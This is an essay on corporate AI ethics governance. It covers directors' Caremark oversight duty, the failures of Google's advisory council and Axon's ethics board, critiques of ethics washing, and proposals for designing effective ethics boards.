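American directors have a legal duty of oversight, which comes mainly from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision by the Delaware Court of Chancery. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Saviano (2024), in *Politicians and nonprofits will struggle to keep AI in check*, describes the standard as minimal. Directors must set up a system of oversight, monitor it and act on any red flags.

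EqualAI describes the duty as a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has systems to identify "mission-critical" legal and regulatory risks and report them to the directors. Courts look at whether a committee is responsible for such risks, whether management must report on them regularly, and whether the minutes show that directors discussed them. Claims used to survive only if plaintiffs could show a systemic failure of governance. More recent cases suggest that directors may also be liable if they ignore clear warnings or are slow to act on a known problem. Neither EqualAI nor Saviano cites a ruling that applied the standard to AI.

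The retailer's directors could probably meet this standard by having their technology committee discuss a quarterly report on the hiring software. That would be an effort to oversee the software, even if it went on rejecting too many women. The directors would be at greater risk if a report showed that the software rejected women at twice the rate of men and they did nothing for a year. Even then, a court might not regard hiring software as mission-critical for a chain of shops.

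*Caremark* suits also differ from the ones Firth-Butterfield warns companies about. Shareholders bring them against directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. A rejected applicant would normally sue the company itself and would have to use another law, such as discrimination law. Her warning therefore gives the company a reason to be careful, but a director who has kept the oversight system running faces little personal risk. Saviano wants directors to go well beyond the legal minimum. One of his five proposed steps is an ethics council, with experts in fields from anthropology to human rights, that would rigorously evaluate the company's uses of AI.

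## Why critics call corporate AI ethics boards weak

Google and Axon each recruited outside experts to advise on the ethics of their technology, much as Saviano recommends. Google's council lasted nine days, while Axon's ethics board lasted about four years, until most of its members resigned together. The two cases went wrong in different ways, though critics often cite them together.

### Google's council

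Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019) explained in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would meet four times that year to discuss hard questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition, and that Google planned to publish a summary. The eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti and a former US deputy secretary of state.

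Two other members were controversial. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens ran a company that develops autonomous systems for the defence industry. Thousands of Google employees had already protested against supplying the US Air Force with AI for drone imaging, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. Acquisti withdrew within days, saying the council was not "the right forum", as Android Authority's *Google's week-old AI ethics group is already a hot mess* reported.

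Fortune (2019) reported that on 1 April a group of employees published an open letter calling for James's removal over her views on transgender people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019) reported that nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed it. Google closed the council on 4 April, saying it "can't function as we wanted".

The episode shows that a company can ruin an ethics board by its choice of members, and that employees can sometimes do what advisers can't. It doesn't show that Google ignores its advisers, because the council had apparently never met. Anna Lauren Hoffmann, of the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review afterwards that Google already had a great ethics resource in many of its own staff.

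### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun weapons and body cameras for the police. Its ethics board consisted of a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, and Axon listened to them for several years. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), Axon kept facial recognition off its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

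The members also spent more than a year on a proposal for drones armed with Tasers. In May 2022 they voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. They took seriously the chance that it would save lives, but according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, most of them thought the technology was irresponsible as long as some police agencies failed to enforce their own policies or punish misconduct.

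On 2 June, shortly after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the drones for schools and other public places. The ethics board had never reviewed that use. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Smith defended the announcement in the Associated Press' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, saying the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety.

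Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. (Schuett and colleagues put the membership at 11, but an 8–4 vote needs 12.) Axon then halted the project, so the resignations seem to have stopped it after the vote had failed to. But members can resign only once, and they then lose any influence over what the company does next.

Axon announced a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council that September. The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led the council, that it advised on "a limited number of products per year", and that Axon's website had none of the council's reports. The old ethics board's reports were no longer on the site either. In July 2023 Axon bought a maker of military drones, though it said it still had no Taser drone for sale.

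The ethics board's advice on facial recognition also held for only a limited time. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that checked faces against watch lists of about 7,000 people. Smith called the pilot early-stage research, and Axon said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. That may be true, and good advice can become outdated when the facts change. But Friedman argued that Axon should publish its evaluations so that others could check them.

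### The toolkit's other examples

The board toolkit came out in January 2020, when Axon's ethics board still looked like a success. The World Economic Forum listed Axon's board among its examples, alongside bodies at DeepMind and Lucid and a committee of the Australian Computer Society. The ethics module added Microsoft's AETHER committee.

Lucid is an odd choice. The Forum checked its links in August 2019, almost three years after Firth-Butterfield left the company, and there is no public sign that the panel was still active then. CMS's *What is an AI ethics board?* describes Lucid as having around ten employees, which, if also true in 2016, would be fewer than the 12 members of the full panel.

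For DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the toolkit listed ethics fellows and several groups of health advisers, which are harder to trace. By April 2023 Schuett and colleagues instead cited an Institutional Review Committee, which oversaw DeepMind's human rights policy and had played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They later described a Responsibility and Safety Council, which makes recommendations on whether DeepMind should continue developing a model, whether it should release the model, and on what conditions. A separate council deals with extreme risks from future systems. Both councils seem to be internal.

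Microsoft's AETHER appears to have survived as part of a larger structure. *Enterprise Patterns*, an undated guide for companies from the AI Council Toolkit, still lists it. But according to the guide, a separate Office of Responsible AI reviews sensitive uses and reports to the board of directors, and a council led by two senior executives sets the direction. AETHER's researchers provide expertise that others have the authority to act on.

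### Four complaints

Critics make several complaints about corporate ethics boards, and the cases support some better than others.

One criticism is that the company picks and pays the board's members. Google's council shows how much depends on who picks them, and Axon's new council, with an executive in charge, shows it better. The evidence that pay is a problem is thin. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*, complained that seats on Google's council were unpaid. Axon paid its members, and they still voted against the company and then quit. Schuett and colleagues report that they received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting, or $15,000 for attending both of the year's official meetings.

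Critics also object that the boards' advice isn't binding. At Axon, for example, the members who resigned said they had always known they were "advisory only". However, a binding vote might not have helped, because they had voted on a police pilot, while Axon announced drones for schools. An enforceable duty to consult them before any announcement would have helped. Axon had promised to consult them, but they couldn't enforce the promise. Ryan Calo, one of the nine who resigned, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

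Critics can fairly accuse only some ethics boards of secrecy. Google intended to publish a summary of its council's discussions, and Axon's first ethics board published reports. The Markup could not find any reports or operating principles published by Axon's second board. The ethics board that Google promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014 was at least as secretive.

Critics' last complaint is that companies use ethics boards as publicity, which they call ethics washing. In April 2019 the Press Herald described "ethical AI" as a buzz phrase that companies attached to committees and job titles. Lucid advertised its panel by saying that it asked whether a product was "great for humanity". But a company can boast about an ethics board and also listen to it, as Axon did for years. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that criticism of AI can also hide our own responsibility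 for the values these systems embody. In Axon's case, the people responsible would include the police departments that buy its products and the voters who pay for them.

These complaints concern corporate ethics boards in general, and none of the critics here names Firth-Butterfield. Searches turn up no comment from her on the failures at Google and Axon or on ethics washing, though she may have discussed them in one of her many interviews. Her 2021 advice to set up ethics boards "and then follow the advice" suggests that she knew companies might not. The closest thing to criticism of the toolkit in the press is a mild remark in Forbes' *The World Economic Forum Jumps On The Artificial Intelligence Bandwagon* (2020). The reviewer, who had read only the overview and the ethics module, called the toolkit "high level" and thought that natural for directors, whose oversight is broad but shallow.

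### Telling a symbolic ethics office from a real one

Outsiders rarely know why a company set up an ethics board. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade's *How can we know if you are serious?* (Canadian Journal of Philosophy, 2025) therefore defines ethics washing by what a company does, regardless of its motives. Under this definition, a company that behaves badly but doesn't boast about its ethics is not ethics washing.

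They then ask when an ethics office, a term that covers ethics boards, is merely symbolic. Their answer is that it is symbolic exactly when it has no power inside the organisation. They take their account of power from a 1971 theory by the sociologist David Hickson and colleagues, on which a unit has power if it meets three conditions to some degree:

- It copes with uncertainty that affects the rest of the organisation, such as how the public or regulators will react to a new product.
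- The organisation could not easily replace it.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of many other units, and the organisation's main work would quickly suffer if it stopped.

An ethics office that meets these conditions is not just for show, because it constrains what other units do and uses those constraints to promote ethical values. An office without that power changes nothing, however thoughtful its members are. Biddle and colleagues think Google's council would have lacked this power even if it had lasted, because unpaid outsiders meeting four times a year would have given advice that Google's developers could ignore.

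They also consider the objection that this is too demanding, since an office that only put up posters about responsibility might still lead an engineer to think twice. They accept that such an office might do some good but still call it performative.

Axon's first ethics board is a harder case for the theory. The board kept facial recognition off body cameras for years, a real change to an important product. Yet when it collapsed, Axon halted one project and otherwise carried on. If centrality means that the company can't easily manage without the office, the board was symbolic, which is hard to believe given its effect on the product. If a little centrality is enough, almost any office that managers sometimes listen to counts as more than symbolic. The theory explains well why an ethics office might last, but it is less useful for judging whether one has made a difference.

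Critics suggest that journalists, auditors and regulators ask whether some projects must have the ethics office's approval, whether it has ever refused approval, whether other departments obey its requirements, what its budget is, and whether the company can dismiss its members. The answers are a better guide to the office's power than the organisation chart. A documented refusal, for example, is good evidence that the office has power.

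Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer honest questions about them, so declining to answer is some evidence of ethics washing, though not proof. There is such evidence against Axon, which declined to let The Markup interview the members of its second council and did not respond directly when asked whether the council was advising on the armed drones.

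A company can pass the test and still deserve criticism. Its ethics office may have real power but too few staff to review most of the company's work. Managers may bypass the office whenever a deadline is close, or the office may even use its power to cover up misconduct.

### Weakness as a matter of design

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier agree that having an ethics board is not enough, but they treat its weaknesses as problems a company can fix. They write mainly for companies that build the most advanced AI, and ask how an ethics board could reduce the risk of serious harm to society. They divide the board's design into responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

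An ethics board can advise leadership, review each release, interpret the company's principles or receive reports from whistleblowers. Giving the board more duties is not always better, because other teams may assess a product's risks less carefully if they know the board will also assess them. This is dangerous when the board's members have time only for a quick check.

The legal structure of an ethics board involves a tradeoff between independence and information. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract, so managers can't simply dismiss it, but it sees only what is public or what the company shares. Members of an internal board know how the company works and whom to ask, but management can fire them.

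The first appointments matter most, as Google found. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should often make them, and that the ethics board should choose later members itself. A company should not be able to remove members because it dislikes their decisions. They also want companies to consider how the public sees a candidate. This might have helped Google, but it might also lead a company to choose uncontroversial members, who may be slow to raise objections.

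Whether an ethics board's decisions should bind the company is the hardest question, partly because even a "binding" decision may not be enforceable. A company that breaks a contract with its ethics board will typically have to pay compensation, but the board can't force it to comply. This applies even to Meta's Oversight Board, whose power over posts rests on a contract. Rights under company law are stronger. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave a special class of shares to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These shares let the trust elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the number it can elect is designed to grow to a majority. Schuett and colleagues call this highly commendable. The trust chooses the directors who oversee the executives, so a trustee who dislikes a product has to rely on those directors to act.

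Critics think legally binding decisions would make an ethics board more effective and its company's promises more believable. They also expect many companies to refuse, because they would have to give up power to the board. A board without legal power can still publish its decisions, and its members can resign. Employees or shareholders may then take its side.

Board members with a binding vote also need to know enough to use it. Axon's members met officially twice a year, with other contact in between, which is probably too little for them to approve every product. A veto limited to a few dangerous uses, which the company would have to report, would be more workable.

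An ethics board's independence also depends on its resources. A company that funds its board year by year can threaten to stop paying, so Meta funds its Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust. Information is harder to secure than money because managers can leave out bad news or bury it in a long document. Schuett and colleagues advise board members to compare several sources and get to know trusted employees.

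This is a good reply to the claim that ethics boards must be weak, but it does less to explain why a company would choose a strong one. The companies that most need restraint have the most to lose by accepting it. Biddle and colleagues suggest that pressure might come from customers, regulation, or people the company needs to keep, such as major investors and scarce engineers. Google's employees applied that kind of pressure in 2019, though to end a council rather than strengthen one.

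### The Lucid panel and the toolkit's ethics board

Put to the same five questions, Lucid's panel does best on resources, while the toolkit mostly hands the questions to the directors.

| Design question | Lucid's panel | The toolkit's ethics board |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advising the company and contributing to public debate | Drafting the ethics code; directors assign the rest |
| Legal structure | Part of the company, with outside members and a line to the chairman | Directors decide, after asking whether it is independent enough |
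| Membership | About 12 planned, including someone to represent children | Directors choose, using four main requirements |
| Decision-making | Advice; no known duty to answer it | Anything from non-binding counsel to approval |
| Resources | Its own budget, of unknown size, and people on product teams | Directors decide |

Lucid's people on the product teams gave its panel a source of information that Google's council would have lacked. But it is unclear from the public accounts how the panel reached a decision or what happened if Stewart disagreed. The toolkit includes a form that leaves directors to name who is responsible for managing conflicts over ethics principles.

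The toolkit addresses secrecy better. The policies that the World Economic Forum asks directors to assign include one on publishing summaries of internal ethical evaluations. If the retailer had such a policy, the public could learn that its ethics board had advised against the hiring software. The head of personnel might then think harder before buying it.

The form has rows for setting up an ethics board and appointing its members, but none for removing members or closing the board. Public information about Lucid's panel doesn't settle those points either.
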